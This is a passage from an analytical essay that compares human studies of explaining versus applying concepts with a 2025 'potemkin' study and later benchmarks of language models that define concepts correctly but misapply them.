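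Practice made participants significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Some of the correlations were negative, so people who controlled the system better tended to answer worse. This may be because good controllers keep the factory near its target, so they see few other situations and have less to say about them. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) also discusses how hard it is to establish whether such knowledge is explicit. A questionnaire may not ask about what a participant could have explained in her own words.

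These cases don't refute the keystone argument, which is only that right answers show understanding and doesn't depend on wrong answers showing a lack of it. An examiner who asked English speakers for the plural rule would unfairly fail many people who use it perfectly, but those failures wouldn't lead him to credit anyone with an ability they lack. The sugar factory experiment is a bigger problem for the examiner, because participants who were instructed gave better answers but controlled the factory no better.

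### How closely the two go together

Most of these researchers were looking for a gap between explaining and applying. Others have asked whether the two help each other, and found that they do. In a 2001 study of fifth- and sixth-graders learning decimal fractions, Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali measured conceptual knowledge (understanding the principles behind decimals) and procedural knowledge (carrying out the steps that solve a problem). Children who began with more conceptual knowledge gained more procedural knowledge, and those who gained more procedural knowledge also gained more conceptual knowledge. The researchers concluded that the two develop in turns, each supporting the other.

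In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later solved problems well had explained much more to themselves, for instance when a step was allowed and which principle it followed from. Better students might simply explain more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues ran an experiment. They asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a text about the circulation of the blood, while ten others read the text twice. The students who explained the text learned more, and those who explained the most all arrived at a correct model of the circulation. Kiran Bisra and colleagues later pooled 69 comparisons between students who were prompted to explain material to themselves and students who weren't. The average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations, which would lift a middling student above roughly 70 per cent of those who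 weren't prompted.

Mazur's remedy for his students' trouble also relied on explaining. He interrupted his lectures with short conceptual questions and had students try to convince their neighbours of their answers. After one such discussion about buoyancy, 29 per cent of the class switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 3 per cent switched from right to wrong. When he set his 1985 final exam again in 1991, the class taught this way did markedly better on the exam's conventional problems, although he had spent less lecture time on them. The two classes had different students, and he had changed other things too, such as requiring reading before class, but the result fits the experiments on self-explanation. Berry and Broadbent similarly found that instruction did improve control of their systems when participants also talked through what they were doing.

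In all these studies, explaining meant more than stating a definition. To say why a step is allowed, or to persuade a neighbour who disagrees, a student must connect the rule to a case. Feynman's students could recite definitions but had had little practice in making such connections. The studies therefore support a teacher who listens to a student reason about examples more than one who accepts a single sentence about haikus. They also show that explaining a concept helps people learn to apply it, which is different from showing that someone who explains it well can already apply it.

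None of these studies reports the share of people who define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues measured this in models but had no human comparison group. The nearest substitute is the adolescent-development study in Bloom's handbook. If its scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, its correlations imply that a student in the top half on the knowledge test will be in the top half on the case studies 60 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated. The knowledge test therefore helps to predict who can apply the principles, but a teacher who relied on it would often be wrong about individual students.

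Strictly speaking, a definition by itself isn't a keystone for people, because a question is disqualified if even one human misunderstanding allows a correct answer. The students who defined real numbers correctly but denied that √2 is complex had such a misunderstanding. The haiku teacher will probably still judge nearly every student correctly, but he would misjudge many of them on Newton's third law.

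Most serious exams test more than definitions. Driving tests, for example, usually combine questions about the rules with time on the road. But the Brazilian candidate's calculation and Mazur's circuit equations show that not just any application question will do. Examiners need a case that people with the wrong idea get wrong, such as √2 for the complex numbers or the truck and the car for Newton's law. To choose one, they must already know which wrong ideas their students are likely to have.

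## Are people's mistakes as few and regular as the argument needs?

Children's arithmetic is a good test of whether an examiner can list students' wrong ideas, because each sum has one right answer and children do hundreds of them. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that he made mistakes at random. He added 87 and 93 and got 11. On a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he wrote 3,191, and the teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

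The boy had set up the word problem correctly, and he added by a consistent rule. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the other. In 87 + 93, the 7 and the 3 make 10, so he wrote 1, and the 8 and the 9 make 17, so he wrote 1 again. In the longer sum, the columns add up to 13, 9, 17 and 3 from right to left, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. Anyone who knows the rule can predict his next wrong answer.

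### Subtraction bugs

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called such a fault a bug, by analogy with computer programs. To find a pupil's bug, they broke the correct procedure into small steps and deleted or altered one. They then ran the faulty version on the pupil's sums and compared its answers with the pupil's. If every digit matched, they had a hypothesis about what the pupil was doing and could test it on new sums. They built the idea into a program, BUGGY, and Burton later wrote a successor, DEBUGGY, that did the matching automatically.

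One example is Borrow-Across-Zero, a bug described in VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983). In 306 − 138, a child can't take 8 from 6, so she has to borrow, but the tens column holds a 0. The correct procedure is to change the 3 to a 2 and the 0 to a 9, which gives 168. A child with this bug changes the 3 to a 2 but leaves the 0 alone. She gets the units right, since 16 − 8 is 8. In the tens column she has 0 − 3, so she borrows from the hundreds a second time and writes 7. That leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds, and her answer is 78.

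The bug predicts that she will also get 305 − 117 wrong, writing 98, but will get 315 − 117 right, because there is no zero to borrow across. A teacher who noted only that she had trouble with zeros could have predicted which problems she would miss, but not the answers she would write.

Two other bugs show why the choice of subtraction problems matters. A child with the Always-Borrow-Left bug always borrows from the leftmost column. A child with the smaller-from-larger bug never borrows and instead subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, as in Ben-Zeev's example, 63 − 29 = 46.

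| Procedure | 63 − 29 | 306 − 138 | 315 − 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 168 | 198 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 34 | 78 | 198 |
| Always-Borrow-Left | 34 | 78 | 108 |
| Smaller-from-larger | 46 | 232 | 202 |

If these were the only bugs, 306 − 138 would be a keystone set by itself, because all three children get it wrong. An examiner who only wants to know whether a child can subtract would need only that sum, but if he set 63 − 29 instead, two of the three children would pass. A teacher who wants to help a child who wrote 78 would need another sum, such as 315 − 117, to find out which of two bugs she has.

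Real children have more than three kinds of bug between them. According to VanLehn, researchers using DEBUGGY on the work of thousands of pupils found 76 kinds in subtraction. Other teams found 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. Some pupils have two or more at once, and 76 bugs can form 2,850 pairs. But after several thousand tests, Brown and VanLehn found that the list was converging, with few new bugs turning up.

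VanLehn also tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others. American textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column sums such as 65 − 19, in which the column next to the units is both the leftmost column and the tens column. A child could conclude from these examples that she should always borrow from the next column, from the leftmost column or from the tens column, since all three rules fit. The first is correct, and the second is Always-Borrow-Left, which six of 375 pupils with bugs had. VanLehn knew of no child with the third, and several experts in diagnosing errors thought that none ever would adopt it.

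This is encouraging for the keystone argument, which works only if people avoid most of the logically possible mistakes. It also means that which mistakes are likely depends on teaching. VanLehn's explanation implies that Always-Borrow-Left should become rarer if a school introduced borrowing with three-column sums, and other bugs might replace it.

### Bugs that come and go

The catalogue leaves many errors unexplained. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors, including BUGGY, failed with about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have had regular bugs that nobody had catalogued, as the boy who wrote 11 once did. Others may have made careless errors, which VanLehn calls slips and which experts make too.

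Bugs are also unstable. VanLehn reports that they often appear and disappear within a short time without any teaching in between, sometimes in the middle of a test. One bug often replaces another, which he calls bug migration. He notes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a 1982 study confirmed this.

Brown and VanLehn's repair theory offers an explanation for why a child's mistakes vary. A child who has never learned to borrow across a zero gets stuck at 306 − 138 and improvises, for example by skipping the step she can't do or by going back and trying another way. If she adds ten to the 6 without taking it from anywhere, she gets 178. If she takes it from the hundreds and ignores the zero, she gets 78. She may improvise differently the next day, so her answers can change although the gap in her knowledge stays the same. The theory predicted this migration between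 errors before anyone had seen it in the data.

When a child switches from one bug to another, a teacher has trouble diagnosing the mistake, but this matters little for the examiner's inference, because 178 and 78 are both wrong. A bug that disappears temporarily is a bigger problem for the inference, because the child can get every sum right on the day of the test and go back to borrowing wrongly the following week. The formal argument excludes this case because it assumes that each person has one interpretation and sticks to it.

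### A physics test built from wrong answers

In physics, researchers used the list of likely mistakes to write the exam. The test Mazur gave his Harvard class was an early version of the Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) published for teachers in *Force Concept Inventory*. The published version has 29 multiple-choice questions on Newton's account of force, each with five options, and needs no calculation. The wrong options, or distractors, come from what students said in interviews. Hestenes and colleagues list 28 misconceptions and the options that suggest each of them. One is that a moving object carries a store of "impetus" that keeps it going until it runs out. Another is that the heavier of two colliding objects exerts the greater force, as with the truck and the car.

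Before a year of physics, 612 pupils in ordinary Arizona high-school classes averaged 27 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent that guessing would give. Afterwards they averaged 48 per cent. An introductory class at Harvard averaged 77 per cent after its course.

Gregg Swackhamer also interviewed 20 students about their answers and was amazed at how predictable they were. Most had firm reasons for their choices, and he had heard those reasons before. Hestenes and colleagues called the misconceptions universal and advised teachers that they need not repeat the interviews with every class. Even among 16 students starting graduate mechanics, three clearly didn't understand Newton's third law and believed that the stronger party in an interaction exerts the greater force.

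The interviews also showed that a right answer was less informative than a wrong one, because students who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students without it fairly often chose the right one for a bad reason. Hestenes and colleagues became suspicious of one question, meant to test how forces on an object combine, because so many students got it right. They realised that a student who thinks the stronger force simply wins could also choose the right option. They therefore advised teachers to treat a score as an upper limit on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above 80 per cent.

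The method has since spread to school mathematics. Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* describes linking 36,000 wrong options in 12,000 questions to the misconceptions that might lead a student to choose them. Eedi found that confusing squaring a number with doubling it becomes less common with age but remains common throughout high school. A multiple-choice question on 2² would not expose this mistake, because both operations give 4.

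### Theories or fragments?

The education researcher Andrea diSessa argues that students have many small intuitions from everyday experience, such as that more effort produces more effect, or that motion dies away. He calls this view "knowledge in pieces". The situation determines which intuition comes to mind, whereas the word "misconception" suggests a wrong theory that the student applies everywhere. In one well-known interview, a university student correctly told him that only gravity acts on a ball after it leaves the hand. When he asked what happens at the top of its flight, she introduced an upward force that gravity balances at that point.

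The Inventory's results contain similar cases. Two of its questions concern whether heavier objects fall faster, and students did much better on the one that resembles the usual classroom example. A student who answered the two differently was not applying a single theory of falling, right or wrong. If diSessa is right, a student may have the right idea in one setting and a wrong one in the next, so the examiner can't simply look for the question that exposes her misreading.

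Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller raised a related doubt in 1995 by checking which questions students tended to get right together. Hestenes and colleagues had divided the Newtonian concept of force into six parts, such as Newton's third law, and written several questions for each. If students held these parts as six separate units, a student who got one third-law question right would tend to get the others right too. Huffman and Heller found no such grouping. They concluded that the questions were only loosely related and that teachers should be careful about saying that the test measures students' understanding of "a force concept".

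Hestenes and Halloun replied in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory* (1995) that the six parts describe Newton's theory and were never meant to describe students' minds. Most students in Huffman and Heller's data had not yet learned the theory, so there was no reason for their answers to follow its divisions. Years earlier, Hestenes and Halloun had written that students' beliefs about motion were "bundles of loosely related and sometimes inconsistent concepts", and they considered their own account of these beliefs nearly equivalent to diSessa's.

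The remaining disagreement was about students with high scores. Huffman and Heller pointed to 103 university students who had scored above 85 per cent. They could calculate the correlation between correct answers to the two questions for 300 pairs, and only 22 of the correlations were above 0.19. They argued that even these students might have learned many separate facts without a coherent concept.

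Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, objected that correlations are a poor guide when almost everyone answers correctly. Suppose 500 students answer two questions. If one student misses both and everyone else gets both right, the correlation is 1. If one student misses the first question and a different student misses the second, the correlation drops to −0.002, even though 498 students still got both right.

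Halloun and Hestenes are right about this, so Huffman and Heller's low correlations don't show whether the high scorers had a coherent concept. As evidence that they did, Halloun and Hestenes rely on interviews and on the students' results in other physics tests. *Confirmatory factor analysis applied to the force concept inventory* (2018) reports that later papers with larger samples found groups of questions that made sense, though none had yet checked its grouping on independent data.

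Both sides agreed that most students leave an introductory course without a coherent concept of force, and that a low score shows that a student lacks one. Hestenes and Halloun also insisted that teachers use the whole test, because a handful of its questions used alone is much less reliable than all 29 together. That advice conflicts with the hope that a keystone set can be very small.

### Slips, guesses and repeated questions

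Test makers deal with irregular errors by asking several questions about each skill and by estimating how often people get a question right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the skill. One widely used statistical method is the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), which assumes that a student needs every skill a question calls for. For instance, 306 − 138 requires borrowing and borrowing across a zero, while 63 − 29 requires only borrowing.

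The model gives each question a slip rate s, the probability that a student who has all the required skills gets it wrong, and a guess rate g, the probability that a student who lacks at least one of them gets it right. Doignon and Falmagne's model has the same two kinds of error. Let η be 1 if the student has all the skills and 0 if she doesn't. Then

P(right answer) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

If η is 1, the second factor is g⁰, which equals 1, so the probability is 1 − s. If η is 0, the first factor equals 1 and the probability is g.

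Hestenes and Halloun judged that a student who thinks like Newton misses fewer than one question in ten on the Inventory, and random choice among five options succeeds one time in five, so we can set s to 0.1 and g to 0.2. Suppose half of a class of 100 understands the third law. We would expect 45 of the 50 students who understand it to answer a question on it correctly, along with 10 of the 50 who don't. A student who answers correctly therefore understands the law with probability 45/55, or about 82 per cent. The probability rises to 99 per cent if she answers three such questions correctly, and falls to 72 per cent if she gets two right and one wrong.

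The result also depends on how many students understood the law to begin with.

| Share of the class that understands | One right answer | Two out of two | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 84% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The haiku teacher is probably in the last row. Most of his students will understand haikus after the lesson, so he would rarely be wrong to conclude that a student who answers correctly understands them, even if the question were poor. In a physics class where a fifth of the students understand the third law, a student who correctly answers a question of the same quality has little better than an even chance of understanding the law.

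These calculations assume that a student who lacks the skill has a fresh chance of guessing right on each question. That isn't true of a child with Borrow-Across-Zero. Apart from slips, she correctly answers 63 − 29, 315 − 117 and every other sum that doesn't make her borrow across a zero. On those sums her "guess" rate is 0.9, the same as the success rate of a child who knows how to subtract, so even a hundred of them wouldn't help an examiner tell the two children apart. Asking more questions of the same kind reduces the effect of luck, but the examiner needs a different kind of question to detect a wrong idea that happens to give the right answer. The DINA model doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to specify which skills each question requires.

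For people, then, passing a keystone set makes understanding probable but not certain. Hardly any real exam would meet the formal definition, and a more realistic standard is that people with a wrong interpretation seldom pass. By this standard, an examiner shouldn't fail a student for a single mistake, and should ask about the same idea in several settings before relying on a pass. The examiner can also be more confident about a class than about any one student, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out in an average. Halloun and Hestenes likewise advise teachers to supplement an individual student's score with other evidence.

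Slip rates, guess rates and the share of candidates who understand the concept also depend on who takes the exam. Teachers have a rough idea of these figures from long experience with students. If a new kind of candidate takes the same exam, the examiner has to measure all three again before he can say how strongly a perfect score indicates understanding.

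## Can models that define a concept correctly also use it?

In the experimental half of their 2025 paper, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts and then use them, and counted how often a model defined a concept correctly but then applied it wrongly. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. All seven came out in 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have released newer models since, so the results describe that generation.

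### Four tasks on 32 concepts

Twelve of the concepts are literary techniques, such as haiku, paradox and slant rhyme (a near rhyme such as "time" and "mine"). Nine come from game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The other eleven are psychological biases, including the sunk cost fallacy.

Each model defined every concept once, which produced 224 definitions. The researchers graded these themselves because some took specialist knowledge to judge. For example, a definition of the Shakespearean sonnet had to give the rhyme scheme and say that the whole poem is in iambic pentameter. They accepted 211 of the definitions (94.2 per cent).

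The next task, classification, tested whether a model could tell genuine examples of a concept from false ones. Each literary and game-theory concept had five of each. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training cutoffs. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game-theory examples.

For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a worry and ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through the freelance site Upwork judged whether the writer of each post showed each of two biases. Three psychologists judged every pairing of post and bias, and the majority view became the correct answer. Across the three subjects, the models gave 2,030 classifications.

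In constrained generation, a model had to write a new example that met extra conditions. A literary prompt might call for an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". A game-theory prompt might call for a game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that beats the alternatives whatever the other player does. For the biases, the model had to illustrate two while avoiding a third. Each model answered once per concept. The researchers graded the literary examples, a computer program checked the games, and psychologists judged the biases.

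In the last task, a model edited an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. The model might fill a gap in a poem, alter the payoffs in a game, or add a line of dialogue to a Reddit post. The same kinds of graders assessed 791 of these edits.

### What the models got wrong

The potemkin rate is the share of application items that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. Across the seven models it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for constrained generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is not directly comparable with the other two, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that pure guessing on yes-or-no questions would score 1 instead of 0.5. The models actually misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples, a lower failure rate than on the other two tasks.

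One online critic halved all three rates, which gives 28, 20 and 20 per cent. But the caption of the paper's results table mentions doubling only for classification, and the detailed results are consistent with this. GPT-4o's failure rate for generating games was 0.78, or seven failures out of nine, and doubling an error rate on nine items can't give 0.78. In the main table of the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44. That must be a slip, because every model in the table has a rate of at least 0.47 and the appendix gives 0.55.

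Some of the errors look very odd right after a correct definition. GPT-4o correctly described the haiku, but when it had to complete a first line ending in "man", it suggested "Old", which makes a line of two syllables instead of five. The model also defined the sunk cost fallacy as continuing an effort solely because of past investment. When asked for a line that would make a Reddit writer commit the fallacy, it wrote one in which the writer refuses to waste any more time arguing, which is nearly the opposite. Mancoridis and colleagues chose their examples to show mistakes that people would not typically make, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

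Error rates also differ widely between subjects. The table below gives the seven models' average error rate in each subject, with the doubling removed.

| Subject | Classification | Constrained generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were better at writing examples of biases than at judging other people's posts, but with games they were much better at judging than at writing. If a model simply lacked the concept, we would expect it to do badly at both, so the task itself must matter a good deal. Claude 3.5 made no errors when it wrote or edited examples of biases, which makes it hard to accept the paper's statement that potemkins are "ubiquitous across all models, concepts, and domains". The overall editing rate also mostly reflects games, which accounted for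 630 of the 791 edits.

The models defined the concept correctly in 211 of 224 cases, so leaving out the wrong definitions removes only 13 pairs of model and concept, and the potemkin rate is almost the same as the plain error rate. A correct definition from these models was therefore weak evidence that they could apply the concept. There were too few wrong definitions to tell whether a model that defines a concept correctly applies it any better than one that doesn't.

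### A definition plus a few examples

A correct definition may be too little evidence that a model understands a concept, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter exams. To pass, a model had to define the concept and correctly classify a set number of examples, from zero to four. They then counted the model as understanding the concept if it classified ten more examples correctly. They report that the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the definition and four examples, an improvement they call modest.

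Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a strict test, however. A student who understands the concept but slips on one question in ten, on average, would pass only 35 per cent of the time. The figure of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that the models understood only four concepts in ten.

A model that classified 72 per cent of examples correctly whatever the concept would get ten in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers' starting figure was 19 per cent, which suggests that the models were reliable on some concepts and poor on others. Extra questions then help an examiner, because each one rules out some of the concepts on which the model is weak. In this analysis, four extra questions doubled the share that passed.

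The exact numbers are not very reliable. Most concepts had only ten examples, so the researchers simulated the longer exams instead of writing new questions, and they left out models that did no better than chance. Still, the result is evidence against using a single question, like the haiku teacher's, to test a model. Whether five questions would be enough depends on how many mistakes the examiner can tolerate.

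### Models that check their own work

A model that answers wrongly may be consistently applying a mistaken idea of the concept, like the boy who wrote down the wrong digit whenever he had to carry, or its answers may not follow any one idea. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. A model that offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then denies that they are one has contradicted itself.

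They ran this check on nine models, adding OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini to the original seven. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, 2,880 in all. The researchers doubled the share of contradictions and called the result incoherence, so that a model answering at random would score 1. The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than random answering.

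A second procedure needs no human graders and works with any benchmark. The researchers gave a model a question from MMLU, and if it answered correctly, they asked it to write five more questions on the same concept. The model answered each of its own questions and then graded the answer in a separate query. To detect models that approve everything, the researchers also had the model rewrite each answer to include a subtle error and grade that version. They counted every grade that differed from the expected one as a potemkin.

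The paper illustrates this with Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the nine models. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked its own answer wrong.

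The overall rate for this procedure was 0.62, or 0.31 before doubling. The table compares the models' rates before doubling on both checks and on the classification task.

| Model | Misclassified examples | Contradicted its own example | Graded its own answers unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 10% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | not tested | 8% | 33% |
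| o3-mini | not tested | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 7% | 41% |
| Overall | 28% | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect a deeper incoherence as well as incorrect understanding. This fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The other five models in the classification task contradicted their own examples less than one time in ten, yet they misclassified between a quarter and a third of the examples that people had written. Most of their errors must have another source, such as a consistent misunderstanding or a disagreement with the graders. This comparison may slightly understate the models' incoherence, because a model is likely to write obvious examples, which are easy to recognise afterwards.

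A model can also badly misunderstand a concept and still have a low incoherence score. If it consistently applied a 5-8-5 syllable pattern to haikus, it would write 5-8-5 poems, accept them as haikus, and have an incoherence score of zero.

### Is the self-grading rate a lower bound?

The researchers describe 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or, as in the example about cousins, the model graded a correct answer as wrong. Either way, it has misunderstood something. The procedure misses every wrong answer that the model approves, so the real number of misunderstandings can only be higher than the number it finds.

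This shows that the model went wrong somewhere in each of those cases, but it doesn't set a minimum for the share of its answers that are wrong, because each case gives it two chances to err. Suppose a model answers wrongly 19 per cent of the time and, independently, grades wrongly 19 per cent of the time. It will then disagree with itself in about 31 per cent of cases. The reported rate is also doubled, which makes it easier to misread. Gemini's rate of 0.86 means that 43 per cent of its grades were unexpected. It doesn't show that Gemini misunderstood at least 86 per cent of the material.

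Some of the disagreements may not involve the concept. The grading prompt required the model to approve an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a right answer because of one imprecise step or an ambiguous question. With the altered answers, the model might fail to insert a real error and then rightly approve the result, which would still count as a potemkin.

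A grader that approved everything, or rejected everything, would be wrong on half the cases and score 1. Llama, Gemini and Qwen2-VL did only slightly better, with 41 to 43 per cent wrong. Their high scores could mean that they were poor graders, whether or not they understood the concepts. The procedure gives good evidence that these models graded their own work unreliably, but weaker evidence about how often they misunderstood a concept, so the phrase "lower bound" suggests too much certainty.

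### No human comparison

The study's most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues thought they could do without a comparison group because their framework assumes that a person who passes a keystone has the concept, which rules out potemkins in people. But stating a definition correctly is not strictly a keystone for people, as the students who denied that √2 is a complex number showed, so the human rate must be above zero.

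The researchers considered whether the tasks might be so hard that people would fail them too, but concluded that they were not, citing errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples are persuasive about particular answers, but they don't show whether a student who could define all nine game-theory concepts would have constructed the required games more often than the models did. Testing a class that had just learned the concepts would settle this and cost much less than the original study.

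The experiment can also be defended without human data. A developer deciding whether to trust a model to spot a sunk cost needs the model's error rate, whatever a student's would be. But the claim that these benchmarks work for people and fail for models is a comparison, and the experiment tested only models.

The objection that people memorise definitions doesn't weaken the finding about models. If the models were also reciting memorised definitions, that would help explain the gap between 94 per cent and 72 per cent and support the researchers' advice not to infer much from a definition.

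### Problems with the tasks and the labels

Constrained generation tests whether a model can meet extra conditions as well as use the concept. For the literary prompts, GPT-4o wrote 60 conditions (20 on theme, 20 on form and 20 on a word to include), and the researchers combined one of each at random. Some of the conditions on form are awkward, such as using no pronouns, no adjectives or no adverbs, so a model could write a correct slant rhyme and still fail because it used an adjective. The paper reports only the overall failure rate, which doesn't separate failures to use the concept from failures to meet the extra conditions.

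Some game-theory prompts seem to have asked for games that can't exist. In a symmetric game, the two players have the same options, and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs, so they must receive the same payoff when both choose the same action. Yet one condition for symmetric games required every number in the payoff matrix to be different, including across the two players. No symmetric game can meet that condition if it is read literally. Another prompt asked for a game that starts at one size and shrinks to another as the players discard bad strategies. The paper gives only a range of 1 to 9 for the sizes, so some prompts may have asked for a final game larger than the original.

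These two concepts account for 14 of the 63 game-theory responses, so faulty prompts alone can't explain the 71 per cent failure rate. Claude 3.5 failed only two of its nine game-theory prompts, which suggests that most were feasible. But the generation results for game theory probably overstate how often the models misunderstood the concepts, since building a matrix to a detailed specification is hard even for someone who knows what a Nash equilibrium is.

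Each model also had only one attempt per concept, so its generation rate depends on about 30 answers, and its rate within one subject on about ten. Claude 3.5 had a rate of 0.23 and Gemini 0.41, but with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.09, the difference could be due to chance. The overall rate of 0.40 is more reliable because it combines seven models, but it covers 32 concepts that the researchers picked, and other concepts might have given a different result.

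The labels for the Reddit posts are the easiest to dispute. In one post, a 19-year-old man says that his girlfriend hides her phone and says little about herself, and that he keeps thinking he isn't good enough for her. From his account alone, the psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that others act from selfish motives while seeing oneself as objective. Reasonable people could disagree, and the paper doesn't report how often the three psychologists did. The psychologists saw a definition of the bias beside each post, whereas the question the paper quotes for the models only names the concept.

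Wrong labels would inflate the models' error rate. As a rough calculation, suppose each psychologist is right 70 per cent of the time and they err independently. The majority of three would then be wrong in about 22 per cent of cases, and a model with a real error rate of 24 per cent would appear to be wrong 35 per cent of the time, which is the seven models' average on the biases. If each psychologist were right 80 per cent of the time, the same apparent rate would mean a real error rate of about 31 per cent. So doubtful labels could account for part of the result, but much of the error would remain unless the psychologists were little better than guessing.

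The doubling is hardest to justify for the same posts. With five genuine and five false examples, a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. The Reddit labels were not balanced by design, so if most posts lacked the bias in question, a model could have beaten 50 per cent by always answering "no".

### Later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the original tasks on later models or with human participants. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which follows the same design. It uses puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The usual test is to apply the rule to one new grid.

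Beger and colleagues set five other tasks. A model had to define the rule by writing a program that carries it out, judge whether five new pairs followed the rule, produce a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. A definition written as a program is much harder to fake than a one-sentence definition of a haiku, because the researchers could run the program on about 300 cases. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, mostly with little time for reasoning.

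The models produced the right output grid for 63 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles, but passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Part of that drop occurs because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one. The drop would have been 7 to 19 percentage points larger if the tests had been unrelated, but a model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others.

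Defining was among the hardest of the five tasks here, whereas in the 2025 experiment it was by far the easiest, probably because a model can recall the definition of a haiku but has to work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made themselves, the models wrote a correct program only 6 to 25 per cent of the time and passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent of the puzzles. Most failures on the new puzzles therefore began with a failure to define the rule, so they provide little evidence about models that can explain a rule but not use it.

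The researchers looked for that gap directly. They took puzzles on which a model's program was correct, meaning that it worked on the examples and the test grid, and compared the program with the model's other answers. When one of those answers was wrong, the program agreed with it only 21 per cent of the time on the public puzzles. This is to some extent inevitable, since a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. But it does rule out the explanation that the models had settled on a slightly wrong rule and were applying it faithfully, because in about four out of five cases the rule they had written down gave a different result from their own answer.

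These later models were also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. The researchers picked 20 puzzles it had passed, all with nontrivial rules, and tested each one ten more times with new grids. GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of them. The single attempt per concept in the 2025 experiment therefore looks like a weakness, because a second attempt could have changed many individual results.

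The study has no proper human comparison either. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them produced the right grid, but nobody measured how people did on the other tasks. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public puzzles, and other models probably did too, which may have raised their scores, while the limit on reasoning may have lowered them.

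A smaller experiment found the gap in physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in imaginary worlds with their own laws of physics. In the typical failure, a model correctly states that a quantity decays exponentially from second to second, but then calculates with a formula from ordinary physics. Often it assumes that an energy decays instead, although the problem doesn't mention one, and calculates the requested quantity from that.

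If the law is that speed halves every second, a model that halves the kinetic energy instead will calculate that the speed falls only to 71 per cent, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. Its answer then contradicts the law it stated correctly. The trial had too few runs per model to show how common the error is, but the models seem to have fallen back on familiar physics, much as Mazur's students did with the current in a circuit.

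## Do language models make the same kinds of mistakes as people?

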